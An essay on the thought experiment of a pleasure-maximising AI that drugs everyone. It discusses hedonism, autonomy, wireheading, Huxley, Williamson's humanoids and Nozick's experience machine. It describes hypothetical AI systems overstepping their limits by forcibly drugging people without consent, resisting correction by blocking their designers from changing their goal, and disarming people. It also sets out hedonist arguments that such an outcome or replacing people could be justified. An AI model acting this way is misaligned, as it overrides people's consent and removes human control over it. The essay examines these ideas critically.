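# An AI that drugs a population to maximise pleasure: hedonism, autonomy and the loss of control

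## The scenario and the ideas needed to judge it

The drugged-population scenario is a thought experiment in ethics and in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. In the scenario, a very capable AI has one goal, to maximise human pleasure. Better jobs, better medicine and fewer wars would raise pleasure, but slowly and at great expense. Drugs that act directly on the brain would raise it immediately and much more cheaply, so the AI drugs everybody and keeps them drugged.

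The image of the drip comes from *Moral Machines*, a 2012 article in *The New Yorker* by Gary Marcus, an American psychologist who writes about AI. He wrote that an all-powerful computer with the task of maximising human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another, and here it stands for any drug that would produce the pleasure. Marcus worried more generally that almost any easy rule he could think of for a powerful machine would go wrong like the genie in the old story, who grants people's wishes literally and so fails to give them what they wanted.

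Muehlhauser and Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also reached this conclusion in 2012, starting from moral philosophy. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, a 2015 case by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper for a student ethics competition, reports their argument, in which a machine optimises for a familiar moral theory. If the theory's goal is to increase pleasure, the machine might hook everyone up to equipment that supplies constant pleasant experiences. If the goal is only to reduce suffering, the machine might kill everyone painlessly, since human suffering would end if there were no humans.

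A *pleasure objective*, the kind of goal Marcus had in mind, scores outcomes only by how much pleasure people feel, as the AI's designers measure it. The *drugged world* is the outcome in which the AI keeps the whole population in chemically produced pleasure and people no longer direct their lives. The alternative is the *free world*, in which people have ordinary pleasures and pains and still run their own affairs. The free world includes pain because comparing the drugged world with a paradise would be too easy.

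### A day in the drugged world

Consider Joan, who is fifty-two and drove a bus until the machines came.

Joan's day has no real beginning, since nothing requires her to get up. She lies on a soft bed in a clean building with forty thousand other people. A pump feeds a drug into a vein in her arm, sensors on her scalp track how good she feels, and when the reading dips the pump changes the mixture. Around what used to be breakfast time, a machine turns her on her side to prevent bedsores. She enjoys this, as she enjoys everything. At some point she has a wonderful memory of the number 9 route in the rain, and then it goes. Her daughter lies two floors below, but when Joan thinks about it at all, she believes the two of them are at the seaside. In the afternoon machines put out a fire in the next building, and Joan never hears of it. Evening comes and nothing changes. If anybody asked how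 she was, she would truthfully answer that she had never felt better.

Nobody asked her beforehand. When the machines reached her town, she hid in the bus depot for two days. The engineers who built the system, and might once have known how to change its goal, lie in the same building with the same pumps in their arms.

The story assumes that the drug keeps working for decades and that an AI would choose to use it. Either assumption may turn out false, but we have to accept both for now to consider the moral question.

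### Soma and the humanoids

Fiction explored this scenario well before AI research did. In *Brave New World* (1932), the English novelist Aldous Huxley imagined a world state whose citizens take a drug called soma, "euphoric, narcotic, pleasantly hallucinant". They take half a gramme for a half-holiday, a gramme for a weekend, and three grammes for "a dark eternity on the moon", then go back to work without a headache. They take the drug themselves and can refuse it. When a colleague offers tablets to the malcontent Bernard Marx, he answers "No, thank you", and the others laugh at him and leave. But the others may be less free to refuse, because the state has taught them slogans in their sleep since infancy, repeating each one tens of thousands of times, including one that recommends soma.

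Huxley returned to soma in his 1958 essay collection *Brave New World Revisited*. In the chapter on chemical persuasion, he describes the drug as a tool of government. The daily ration kept people content and stopped subversive ideas from spreading. He treats their enjoyment of it as incidental and mentions it only in a parenthesis. Huxley's dictator uses pleasure to secure obedience, whereas Marcus's computer aims at pleasure and produces obedience as a side effect.

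Huxley also asked how a ruler would get people to take the pills, and thought that making them available would probably be enough. American doctors were then writing forty-eight million prescriptions a year for tranquillisers, and patients refilled most of them. If he was right, a ruler might need very little force to drug a population, at least at first.

"With Folded Hands", a story by the American science-fiction writer Jack Williamson published in the July 1947 issue of the magazine Astounding, adds the use of force. Underhill, a salesman, meets one of the humanoids, sleek black robots controlled by a single machine brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. The robot wants him to sign over his business. It says that humanoids exist only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind, and when he refuses, it tells him, "You have no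 choice, really."

The second half of the story, which Moskowitz, in *Doorway Into Time*, reprinted, is grimmer. The humanoids take away kitchen knives, sewing needles, footballs and any novel about unhappy people in danger. They forbid science, because laboratories can produce dangerous things. Many people hate this life, and the humanoids treat the worst cases with "brain surgery, drugs, and hypnosis" until they are happy. Sledge, the old man who invented the machines, has tried to rewrite the Prime Directive and failed: he had designed the central brain to protect the Directive from human meddling, and that included his own. He builds a weapon in secret. It fails, the machines operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no idea that he ever invented anything, remarking that whoever designed the humanoids did a wonderful job. Underhill, terrified, announces that he is perfectly happy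 too and that there is no need to operate. (So a survey of happiness on his planet would be worth very little.)

The machines make a grander offer in a sequel, *Humanoids* (Williamson, 1949), which came out in hardcover in 1949 (Fantasy Literature, *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson*). One of them promises a president and his ministers an end to war, poverty, toil and crime. In return, the government must let the humanoids monitor communications and, on an agreed date, surrender all its military equipment, so people have nothing left to resist with by the time they learn what the service is like.

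The Prime Directive combines happiness with safety and usually puts safety first, so it is not quite a pleasure objective. That is why Underhill's wife ends up in tears over her confiscated sweets. An AI with a pure pleasure objective would consider her weight only if it affected her pleasure. It would also have no reason to wait until she complained, and could start the treatment immediately.

### Five terms

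*Hedonism about well-being* is the view that a life is good or bad for the person living it only because of the pleasure and pain it contains. If Joan's husband had an affair that she never found out about and that never changed how she felt, hedonism implies that it didn't harm her. Hedonists usually count any experience that feels good as pleasure, including enjoying a sunset as well as a hot bath, so Joan's drug has to supply more than bodily pleasure.

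*Hedonistic utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain. On this view, a nurse with a single dose of morphine should give it to the patient whose pain it will relieve most, even if the other patient is her brother. People often treat the two views as one, but a person can accept the first and reject the second. Someone who did so could think Joan's new life very good for her and still deny that anyone had the right to put her into it.

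*Autonomy* is a person's capacity to direct their life by their own reasons and values, without another's control. Joan exercised hers when she turned down a better-paid desk job because she thought driving a bus was more useful to people. Her decision was autonomous even if it gave her less pleasure over the years.

*Paternalism* means interfering with people for their own good, against their will or without their consent. The humanoids give a clear example when they take away the sweets, explaining that the slightest excess weight shortens life.

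*Wireheading* means producing reward or pleasure by acting directly on the brain instead of through its normal causes. A person with an electrode in their brain could press a button and feel the joy of winning a race without having run one. Researchers also use the word for an AI that tampers with its own reward signal, such as a game-playing program that overwrites its score. In the drugged world, the AI wireheads the people rather than tampering with its own signal.

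### Sedation and euphoria

The dopamine drip scenario requires a euphoric drug, which makes experience feel intensely good. A sedative dulls experience, reducing fear and pain but also interest in anything. Most people who picture the drip probably imagine rows of slack faces, which is how sedated people would look, and discussions of the scenario shift from euphoria to sedation without anyone noticing.

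In his 1958 chapter, Huxley explains that soma combined three effects that real drugs produce separately. It calmed people, as the tranquillisers of the 1950s did, gave them visions, as LSD does, and stimulated them. He contrasts the "active euphoria" of the stimulant with the "negative happiness" of relief from anxiety and tension. He thought chemists had already found fair substitutes for each effect, though he doubted that soma itself would ever exist. He also saw that the difference matters to a ruler, who would push stimulants in a national emergency and tranquillisers in quiet times, when alert subjects could cause trouble.

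It matters even more to a hedonist, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each hour of a life is scored from −10 (agony) to +10 (bliss), with 0 for an hour that feels neither good nor bad. In the free world, Joan is awake for sixteen hours at an average of +2, so her day totals 32. Under heavy sedation she feels almost nothing for twenty-four hours, and her day totals 0. On a euphoric drug that keeps her at +8 around the clock, it totals 192. Sedation therefore makes her worse off by the hedonist's measure. It would help only someone whose days held more pain than pleasure, such as a patient in chronic pain who averaged −3 over sixteen waking hours, for a total of −48.

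So the complaint that drugs would turn a population into zombies is a good objection to sedation, and hedonists can agree with it. It needs a further argument to work against euphoria, since Joan feels a great deal. Williamson's story blurs this distinction between sedation and euphoria. The humanoids call Sledge very happy after his operation, but he has a "cheerful blankness" and bright, empty eyes, and he falls asleep during the visit. A reader who pities him may simply doubt that he feels much.

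### Six features that come apart

Joan feels more pleasure, but she also does nothing, has lost contact with reality, never consented, is under an AI's power, and cannot be changed back. Someone who recoils from the story may be reacting to only one or two of these features, and can find out which by changing one at a time and keeping the rest fixed.

- Take away the pleasure. The pump holds a sedative, and everything else stays as it was. Hardly anyone would defend this version, which suggests that the pleasure is doing real work in whatever appeal the original has.
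- Give back activity. The drug leaves people alert, like a pill then in testing that Huxley describes, whose users supposedly needed less sleep and thought faster. Joan drives her bus all day in bliss. (To hold the rest fixed she must still be badly deluded; say she takes every passenger for an old friend and thinks her daughter is at school.)
- Give back contact with reality. Joan lies on the bed as happy as before, but she knows where she is, what the pump contains and who lies two floors below. None of it troubles her.
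- Add consent. The AI explains the drug truthfully to every adult, would leave alone anyone who declined, and finds that everyone accepts. Joan walks into the building on her own feet.
- Replace the AI. A committee of human pharmacologists runs the same pumps, and nobody can remove the committee. Huxley's ten World Controllers come close to this.
- Make the change reversible. This takes more than a drug that wears off. Joan might be clear-headed within a day if the pump stopped, but the pump does not stop. People also need some way of stopping it. Suppose, then, that the AI wakes everyone for one sober week a year and shuts the system down if they vote for that. It still governs the other fifty-one weeks.

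The last variation separates two things that people tend to confuse when they call an outcome "irreversible": a drug's effect on the brain, and *loss of control*, when people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI that governs what happens to them. Sledge suffered loss of control without any drug's effect on his brain. His mind was clear when he went to change the Prime Directive, and the machines carried him off to a spaceship.

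Four views of the drugged world differ over which feature is decisive. Hedonists think it is the rise in pleasure, and that the other five matter only through their effects on pleasure and pain. Those who think Joan now has a poor life point to the loss of activity and of contact with reality. They often have in mind Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like while they lie connected to it. Those who think the AI has wronged Joan point to her lack of consent. Those who fear loss of control above all point to the fact that nobody can undo the change, whatever people later think of it.

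## The hedonist case for a drugged but happy population

If the drug works as the story assumes, a hedonist has to say that the machines made Joan much better off. Her pleasure has risen from about +2 to +8 on the scale, and hedonists judge how well someone is doing by pleasure alone. Few philosophers enjoy defending this conclusion, but the steps that lead to it are short, and most of them seem reasonable on their own.

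### Why only pleasure would count

Somebody with toothache knows from having it that it is bad. Hedonists think the goodness of pleasure is just as plain to anyone feeling it, and that nothing else is so plainly good. A person can hold a medal or a large cheque and still sensibly wonder what good it is.

Other things seem good too, and hedonists explain this by the pleasure they lead to. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, gives the example of a piece of cake, whose goodness depends on how much pleasure it gives the people who eat it (perhaps minus any harm to their health). Hedonists think friendship, knowledge and freedom are also good only as means, which is much harder to accept.

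The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp tries to make the hedonist case easier to accept by imagining a life without pleasure. In a workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) describes a woman, R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances, has all the virtues and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it. She keeps going, perhaps out of duty. Crisp doubts that this life is any good for her. He also doubts that R could care whether it was, since caring about something involves feeling pleased or upset at how it fares.

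R's life does look bleak, but the example shows only that achievement is worth little without enjoyment. Someone could accept that and still think an enjoyed achievement is better than an enjoyed delusion. Crisp considers a similar reply about the appreciation of art, and answers that if appreciation can add to a life alongside enjoyment, it ought to be able to add something alone. It isn't obvious why, since appreciation might add value only when combined with enjoyment.

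Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, tries to close this gap. He holds that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it changes what her experience is like. If a good life needed both pleasure and fame, a woman who had both could lose her fame without hearing about it, feel exactly as before, and yet be worse off, which Bramble thinks cannot be right. For readers who don't share this intuition, he adds an argument about the dead. If fame could benefit people without affecting their experience, it could also benefit them after death. Vincent van Gogh has had enormous posthumous fame, yet his lonely and despairing life remains a sad one, and Bramble concludes that the fame did not benefit him. He admits that it might have improved van Gogh's life slightly and left it sad overall, but he can think of no principled reason why such benefits would always be slight.

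If Bramble is right, the source of a pleasure cannot matter in itself. A wedding and a pump are both ways of producing a feeling, and a hedonist can prefer weddings only for practical reasons, such as that pumps break down. (Nozick's experience machine is the best-known attempt to resist this step.)

The weakest part of the case is the claim that we know pleasure is good by experiencing it. *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, an online essay, objects that if a pleasure's value is something beyond the feeling itself, then being directly aware of the feeling doesn't make anyone directly aware of its value. And even someone who knew for certain that pleasure was good would still have to learn from cases like R and van Gogh that nothing else was.

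Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who first stated classical utilitarianism in 1789, wrote that mankind is under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure, which determine both what people ought to do and what they will do (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry). The second claim is probably false. For example, someone might turn down a desk job because she thinks driving a bus is more useful to others. But a hedonist doesn't need that claim, since pleasure could be the only thing worth having even if people often pursue other things.

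### Adding up a town

Hedonistic utilitarians go on from what is good for Joan to what is best overall. Bentham measured a pleasure chiefly by its intensity and duration, and then by the number of people who feel it. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, one of the few who still defend the classical doctrine, has a modern version. In *Narrow hedonism*, Tännsjö (2007) assumes that each sentient being is at some "hedonic level" at each moment, meaning how its whole experience feels. He holds that we ought to maximise the total, which is level times duration, summed over everyone. In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Tännsjö (1998) measures duration in felt time, so an afternoon that a drug made feel like a week would count as a week.

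In the free world, a town of a thousand people might have nine hundred whose days are like Joan's old ones, worth 32 each, and a hundred with chronic pain, whose days are worth −48 each. The town's total for the day is 28,800 minus 4,800, or 24,000. In the drugged world, everyone's day is worth 192, so the total is 192,000.

That is eight times as much, so even if the drug killed everybody after five years, the town would still have had as much pleasure as in forty years of freedom.

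Sedating the town instead would eliminate its 24,000 a day. Even the hundred people in pain would gain far more from the euphoric drug than from sedation, so a consistent hedonist would sedate only people whose pain nothing better can relieve.

The sum counts only level, time and number of people. It treats +2 for Joan and +2 for her neighbour as the same amount, a comparison Tännsjö defends as meaningful, though hard to make with any precision. It also doesn't depend on who gets the pleasure. Moving one person from +8 to a full day of agony at −10 would lower the town's total by 432, and raising everyone else by a fiftieth of a point would more than make up for it. Tännsjö accepts a similar implication, that we may have to torture one person to make many very happy people happier by amounts too small for them to notice. He calls this the "ultra repugnant conclusion" and says he did not go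 looking for it, but he keeps the theory.

The drugged population also hasn't consented, but Tännsjö thinks consent should not count in the calculation. His example is a retired carpenter who would like to see his two children more often but never travels, because no benefit seems to him worth any increase in his risk of dying. A friend, a retired doctor, offers him a harmless medicine that would relax this attitude. Consistent with that attitude, he refuses it because it would make him willing to take risks. She then bakes it into his birthday cake. He loses his fear, realises what she has done, and thanks her. Tännsjö says without hesitation that she did the right thing, and would say so however small the improvement, provided there were no bad side effects.

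It's a good example, but perhaps too kind to his side. The carpenter already wanted to see his children, and the medicine removed something that stood in his way. Afterwards he plans his own journeys, whereas Joan's drug took away nearly everything she wanted to do, including seeing her daughter.

Another of Tännsjö's cases is closer to Joan's. Surgery has cut the link between a man's will and his decisions. Someone else now controls his decisions through a device in his brain, and he is made to like them afterwards. He is slightly happier than before but never acts autonomously again. Tännsjö grants that this man is no better than a child and in some respects like a machine, and asks, "But so what?" Two stipulations help his argument: the man chose the operation freely, and whoever controls him takes good care of him. Joan made no such choice, and she has good care only as long as the AI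 keeps providing it.

### Hedonists who dislike the pump

Even J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian philosopher with strong sympathies for Bentham, hesitated to endorse a life of artificial pleasure. In his 1973 outline of utilitarian ethics, he imagined a man of the future with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends much of the rest of his time at the switch. Smart asked whether all our ethical planning should lead to this, and answered that surely it should not. He explained his reluctance by the meaning of "happy". To call someone happy is partly to describe him as contented and partly to look with favour on being in that state oneself, so we can grant that the man is contented and still refuse to call him happy.

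This explains the reluctance without justifying it. The refusal reflects the speaker's attitude, and the man at the switch feels just as good whether or not anyone approves. People who had grown up with electrodes might well approve, and they would then be correct to call one another happy. A hedonist who wants to condemn the pump has to find something wrong with the pleasure itself.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill ranked pleasures by quality as well as quantity. He thought one pleasure is more desirable than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it, apart from any sense of moral obligation. It is higher in quality if they would not give it up for any amount of the other. A story of Crisp's shows why a hedonist might want such a ranking. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, or the life of an oyster,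 which will last as long as the soul likes. The oyster feels only mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. If only the quantity of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's.

The usual objection to Mill is that if the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, quantity is enough to rank them, and if they are better because they are nobler, something other than pleasure has value. Tännsjö finds the second part of this objection decisive, and thinks that anyone who follows Mill is no longer a hedonist. In the 2003 draft, Crisp tries to avoid both conclusions. A woman who has just read *Pride and Prejudice* may say that no quantity of iced lemonade could give her the enjoyment she got from its wit and its characters. On his account, the novel's qualities explain why she enjoyed it so much, but only the enjoyment is good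 for her.

Even if this works, it gives little protection against a clever drug. In the draft, Crisp defines a pleasure roughly as an experience that someone desires because of how it feels, and the stronger the desire, the better the experience is for her. He then imagines an angel who adjusts the soul's desires until it would want the oyster's pleasures much more than Haydn's. Crisp concludes that the hedonist must "bite the bullet" and accept that the oyster's life would then be better. An AI could change people's desires in the same way. The published version, *Hedonism reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006), instead defends the older view that enjoyment is a special tone of feeling. On that view, an AI that made Joan want her experiences more would do her no good unless they also felt better. This difference matters because the brain handles liking and wanting partly separately.

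Mill's test is also awkward to apply here because it relies on judges who have known both pleasures, which excludes anyone who has never been on the pump. Joan qualifies if she can still remember the number 9 route well enough to compare the two.

David Pearce, a British philosopher, has campaigned since 1995 for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, Pearce (2017) rejects both the "opiated contentment" of Huxley's novel and a world in which everyone stimulates their own reward centres. He wants people always to feel better than neutral, at levels far beyond today's best moments, while their mood still rises and falls with what happens to them. His model is the small minority psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are extremely happy by ordinary standards but still respond to their surroundings, and tend to be energetic and productive. Genetic engineering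 would give everyone that temperament, or a much stronger version of it, so bad news would take a person from feeling wonderful to feeling very good. Joan's bliss, by contrast, is uniform, so she would feel the same if the fire were in her own building.

Pearce also thinks that preventing pain should always come before creating pleasure, which is unusual for a hedonist. But his main objection to uniform bliss is practical. He argues that people need their moods to judge how things are going, and that people in permanent ecstasy would not want to raise children, so universal wireheading would end "the human experiment".

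Bramble's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks the pleasure itself would soon be worth nothing. In his view, a pleasure adds to a life only if it brings something new in how it feels. Exact repeats can refresh or relax us, and so help us go on to new pleasures, but they add nothing in themselves. He developed the idea to address the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Porky, who spends many happy years having sex with pigs. Porky's pleasures quickly become repetitive, whereas each friend, book or piece of music can bring a new kind of pleasure. By the same reasoning, Joan's first week at a steady +8 on the pump might add to her life, but the next thirty years would add almost nothing.

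Bramble's theory loses its appeal when applied to pain. His summary treats pain in the same way as pleasure, so one life goes worse than another by having new kinds of pain, or the same kinds to a higher degree. A hundredth migraine exactly like the first would then, in itself, make a life no worse, and few people who have migraines would agree. If variety is what counts, an AI could also meet the theory's requirement by varying the mixture of drugs.

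In another argument, about the experience machine, Bramble suggests that the best pleasures may be those of love, which in ordinary life seem to require somebody who really loves us. People who only pretend get small things wrong, such as a gesture or the timing of a joke, and over the years we miss something even if we never find out why. Perhaps no machine could get these things right. The obvious objection is that this changes the example, since *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974) stipulates that the machine gives "any experience that you desired". Bramble accepts that if a machine could supply the full pleasures of love, plugging in would be best for a person. He adds that we can hardly imagine how it would do this, so we can learn little from our reluctance to plug in. His hedonism is therefore a reason to reject a drug that gives Joan a warm glow and a false belief about the seaside,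 but it would be a reason to favour one that could fully replace her daughter's company.

### Who looks after the pumps

In an ordinary world, a hedonist has excellent reasons to keep people active. Somebody has to grow food, make the drug and put out fires. Future people matter too. If the thousand people on the pumps have no children and all die after forty years, the free town overtakes them in total pleasure once it has lasted 320 years, as many towns have. Hedonists also have to consider the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim directly at pleasure often get less of it than people absorbed in something else. Crisp uses this paradox to explain why a hedonist should treat achievement and understanding as good guides to happiness. Tännsjö thinks it may be useful for people to go on believing that autonomy is valuable in itself, even though he thinks the belief is false.

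An AI that does the upkeep removes most of these objections. It can run the farms and the drug factory, and in Joan's story it already fights the fires. It can raise children and connect them to pumps of their own, so the drugged town need not die out. The paradox of hedonism concerns people who seek pleasure by their own efforts, and Joan makes none. A belief in autonomy stops being useful once nobody has decisions to make. Pearce grants that in the far future we might hand everything unpleasant or mundane to machines while we "enjoy uniform orgasmic bliss", and says that his dismissal of wireheading may have been too quick.

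A hedonist still has one reason to keep some people off the drug, which is to insure against a breakdown. Suppose ten people in the town stay off it to watch the machines, living at Joan's old level. That lowers total pleasure by 1,600 out of 192,000, or less than one per cent. If a breakdown would end all the pleasure, the ten watchers are worth having if they lower the chance of one by a percentage point. Pearce's advice to aim for intelligence as well as happiness, at least until we understand the full implications of what we are doing, follows the same reasoning on a larger scale.

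But this argument only justifies keeping ten people awake, while the other 990 stay on the pumps. It also weakens as the AI becomes more reliable than its watchers, and it fails if the watchers have no control over the AI.

### Minds that feel more

Joan is an inefficient source of pleasure. She needs food, warmth and turning in bed, and her brain evolved for other purposes. If another kind of mind could feel ten times as much pleasure on the same resources, and only total pleasure counts, then the AI should let Joan die and build that mind instead.

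Tännsjö reached nearly the same conclusion without any AI. He starts from the case of the carpenter. He reasons that if there is nothing wrong in principle with changing a man's character against his will, there is probably nothing wrong with exchanging him for somebody else, because no sharp line separates changing a person greatly from replacing that person. He concludes that if a slightly happier person could take our place, do everything we do a little better and make the people we love a little happier too, without pain or bad side effects, we would have a "positive obligation" to go. He says he might not notice if his own wife were exchanged for a different but similar person, and that it would be irrational to feel differently on finding out.

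To those who find this monstrous, he replies that new generations replace old ones anyway, and asks what is so terrible about that. The comparison helps less than he thinks. Most people think it is sad that their parents die and accept it because nobody can prevent it, whereas an AI that replaced everyone would be doing it on purpose.

Other hedonists might doubt that the new minds would feel anything. Pearce is sceptical that computers of the usual design will ever be conscious in an interesting way. If they can't be, replacing people with computers would destroy all the pleasure there is, and a hedonist should oppose it more strongly than anyone. This objection wouldn't rule out replacing Joan with a vat of living brain tissue built for bliss. Pearce also thinks maximising happiness is far less morally urgent than ending suffering. On that view, nobody would have to replace happy people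 with happier ones. But because people who don't exist don't suffer, a strict priority on ending suffering could also justify eliminating everyone.

A hedonist could instead change the sum so that it counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. The happier minds would then have no claim to be created, and Joan would be safe from them. But the hedonist would also lose the argument about the town's future. Many of the people who would live there over the next 320 years will exist only if we choose one way rather than another, so their pleasure would no longer count in favour of keeping the town free.

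Hedonists concede least if they give up the sum and keep hedonism about well-being. Crisp's hedonism is a theory of what is good for a person, and it leaves open whether other things have value as well. On this view, a successor's pleasure does nothing for Joan, so replacing her doesn't benefit her. Bramble goes further and denies that hedonism would make it permissible to force something on people merely because they would enjoy it. Hedonists who reply in this way can still think that the pump is the best thing that ever happened to Joan, but they can no longer cite the town's 192,000 as proof that the machines were right to take her from the bus depot.

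## The case that a good life needs more than pleasure

Most philosophers who write about well-being think hedonists are wrong about Joan. They can accept that she feels better than she ever did on the number 9 route and still think she has lost most of what made her life good. Their best-known argument comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who first made it in a 1974 book on political philosophy and returned to it in 1989.

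### Nozick's machine

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank so that she feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library of other people's lives, and comes out for ten minutes or ten hours between choices. While inside, she thinks it is all really happening. Nozick asks whether we would plug in for life.

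Nozick adds conditions to remove some irrelevant reasons for refusing to plug in. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. A few moments of distress beforehand shouldn't outweigh a lifetime of bliss. In the 1989 version, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and a random device can add uncertainty for people who want it. Nozick also sets aside comparisons with a life of torture. He asks whether life on the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, as it should be if nothing matters except how a life feels.

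Nozick thinks we would refuse to enter the experience machine, and gives three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank isn't brave or kind or witty; he calls her "an indeterminate blob". Finally, the machine confines us to a world made by people, where we have no contact with any deeper reality.

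Nozick then asks whether better machines could meet these objections. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, so a coward could become brave before getting into the tank. He thinks we still wouldn't plug in. Perhaps we want to make a difference to the world, so he adds a result machine, which produces whatever results we would have produced. Joan could use one to get her passengers home while she floated. What disturbs him most about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that what we want is to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for us. (The drugged world has something like a result machine already. Fires go out and food arrives, and none of it is Joan's doing.)

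By 1989 Nozick argued mainly that contact with reality matters. Few parents would want their child's happiness to depend on never discovering that a spouse was having affairs and that friends only pretended to admire the child's work. Someone deceived in this way is happy because he thinks he is loved, but he wants to be loved, not just to think he is. Nozick also considers a machine that gives everyone matching illusions, so that Joan and her daughter would both seem to be talking to each other at the same seaside. He finds this less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable.

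### From refusing the machine to what is good for us

A quick version of the argument is that we care about things other than how our lives feel, so those things matter too, and a good life therefore takes more than feeling happy. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) objects that this uses "matter" in two senses, since something can matter to a person because she cares about it or because it makes her life good. Joan may hope it won't rain on Saturday, but dry weather isn't part of what makes her life good. Similarly, nearly everybody wants to be rich, but plenty of people live good lives without money.

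Even if nearly everyone wants something for its own sake, it doesn't follow that it is good for them. Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies have put a chemical in cigarettes that makes almost everyone want to smoke and want nothing else. The smokers don't enjoy smoking, and they refuse a cure because it would make them stop wanting to smoke. It is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go well.

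The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a claim because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) give a version that runs roughly like this:

1. As far as experiences go, life on the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality anyway, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
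3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality really is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

This version allows for a few people who would happily plug in, but a better explanation at step 3 or 4 would refute it. People might refuse because wires in the skull frighten them, or because they prefer whatever they are used to, and researchers have run surveys to find out. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, suggests that people may refuse out of attachment to their families, and would do so even if the machine were better for them. Kawall thinks most people would also refuse an extremely happy and productive life that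 made other people happier, if they could never see their family and friends again, even though that life would be entirely real.

In a 2016 survey of the debate, Bramble argues that Nozick never meant to infer anything from what people want. On his reading, Nozick's question about whether we would plug into the experience machine is only meant to make vivid a direct judgement that plugging in would not be best for a person. Hedonism implies that it would be best, so if that judgement is right, hedonism is false. This argument is valid, and worries about power cuts don't affect it, because it also applies to a stranger on a machine that will in fact never break down. But it depends entirely on the intuition that plugging in would not be best.

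Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, appeals to a different intuition, about two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and the other on the machine. If the real one is better, something besides experience must count. Lin thinks this gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one. Weijers and Nicholls call reality a "freebie" in this comparison. Choosing it gives up no pleasure, so anyone who is less than completely certain of hedonism should prefer the real life to be safe. That is a good reason to distrust what people would choose as evidence against hedonism. But Lin asks which life is better, and a cautious hedonist could choose the real life while still believing that the two were equally good.

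Joan's case doesn't have this problem, because her two lives feel very different. The pump gives her 192 points of pleasure a day, and her old life on the buses gave her 32. Anyone who thinks her old life was better must think that other things in it made up for the 160-point difference.

### Silverstein's reply

Silverstein tries to explain why we would dislike the machine even if it were good for us. On his account, we keep wanting what has made us happy before, and after a while we want it for its own sake. He says he began studying philosophy because he enjoyed it, and would now carry on for some time even if the enjoyment stopped. Our desire for reality develops in the same way, because we repeatedly find that being deceived ends in suffering. We also learn that chasing happiness directly tends to fail. So we recoil from a machine that offers happiness directly and cuts us off from reality.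 Silverstein takes this reaction as a sign that our intuitions are working properly. They suit a world where losing touch with reality hurts, and the machine is an exception to this.

Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Treating other things as valuable in themselves may be the best way to get pleasure in the actual world, so hedonists should expect people to have intuitions that seem to contradict hedonism.

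This applies well to Joan. She learned to care about the truth in a world where a driver who wrongly believed the road was clear could kill somebody. Her false belief about the seaside causes no such harm, because the machines deal with whatever she fails to notice.

Silverstein also makes the bolder claim that if all our desires come from happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us in itself. This doesn't follow, because where a desire comes from doesn't settle the value of its object. A girl may come to love the piano because her teacher gave her sweets, but the sweets needn't be the only good thing about her lessons. Silverstein also admits in a footnote that happiness may not be the only source of our desires, in which case hedonism has less to explain.

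Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that Silverstein's argument requires psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure motivates us, and that people who turn down the experience machine are counterexamples to that view. Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, also defends the machine as an argument against psychological hedonism and replies to Silverstein's criticisms. But Silverstein agrees that people want things other than pleasure. His claim is about how they came to want them, and he predicts that people will refuse to plug in.

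Bramble raises harder questions for Silverstein. He asks how my own desire for reality would make me think that reality is good for people in general. Bramble finds it highly intuitive that plugging in wouldn't be best, yet he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. He also asks which intuitions about well-being we can still trust. Our conviction that pleasure is good presumably has a history too, so a hedonist can't rely on it while dismissing the other conviction for having one. Silverstein gives us reason to trust our reaction to the machine less, without adding much support for hedonism.

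He also suggests that we may be confusing whether a life is ugly, or unworthy of a human being, with whether it is good for the person living it. The philosopher James Griffin wrote that he preferred reality because it would make a better life for him, but Silverstein points out that Griffin gave no argument for this. This confusion is a greater worry with the pumps, because forty thousand people lying blissfully in one building is a fairly repulsive sight. Anyone who thinks Joan's life is bad for her, and not just unpleasant to look at, needs to explain what she is missing, and rival theories of well-being give different answers.

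### What Joan is missing

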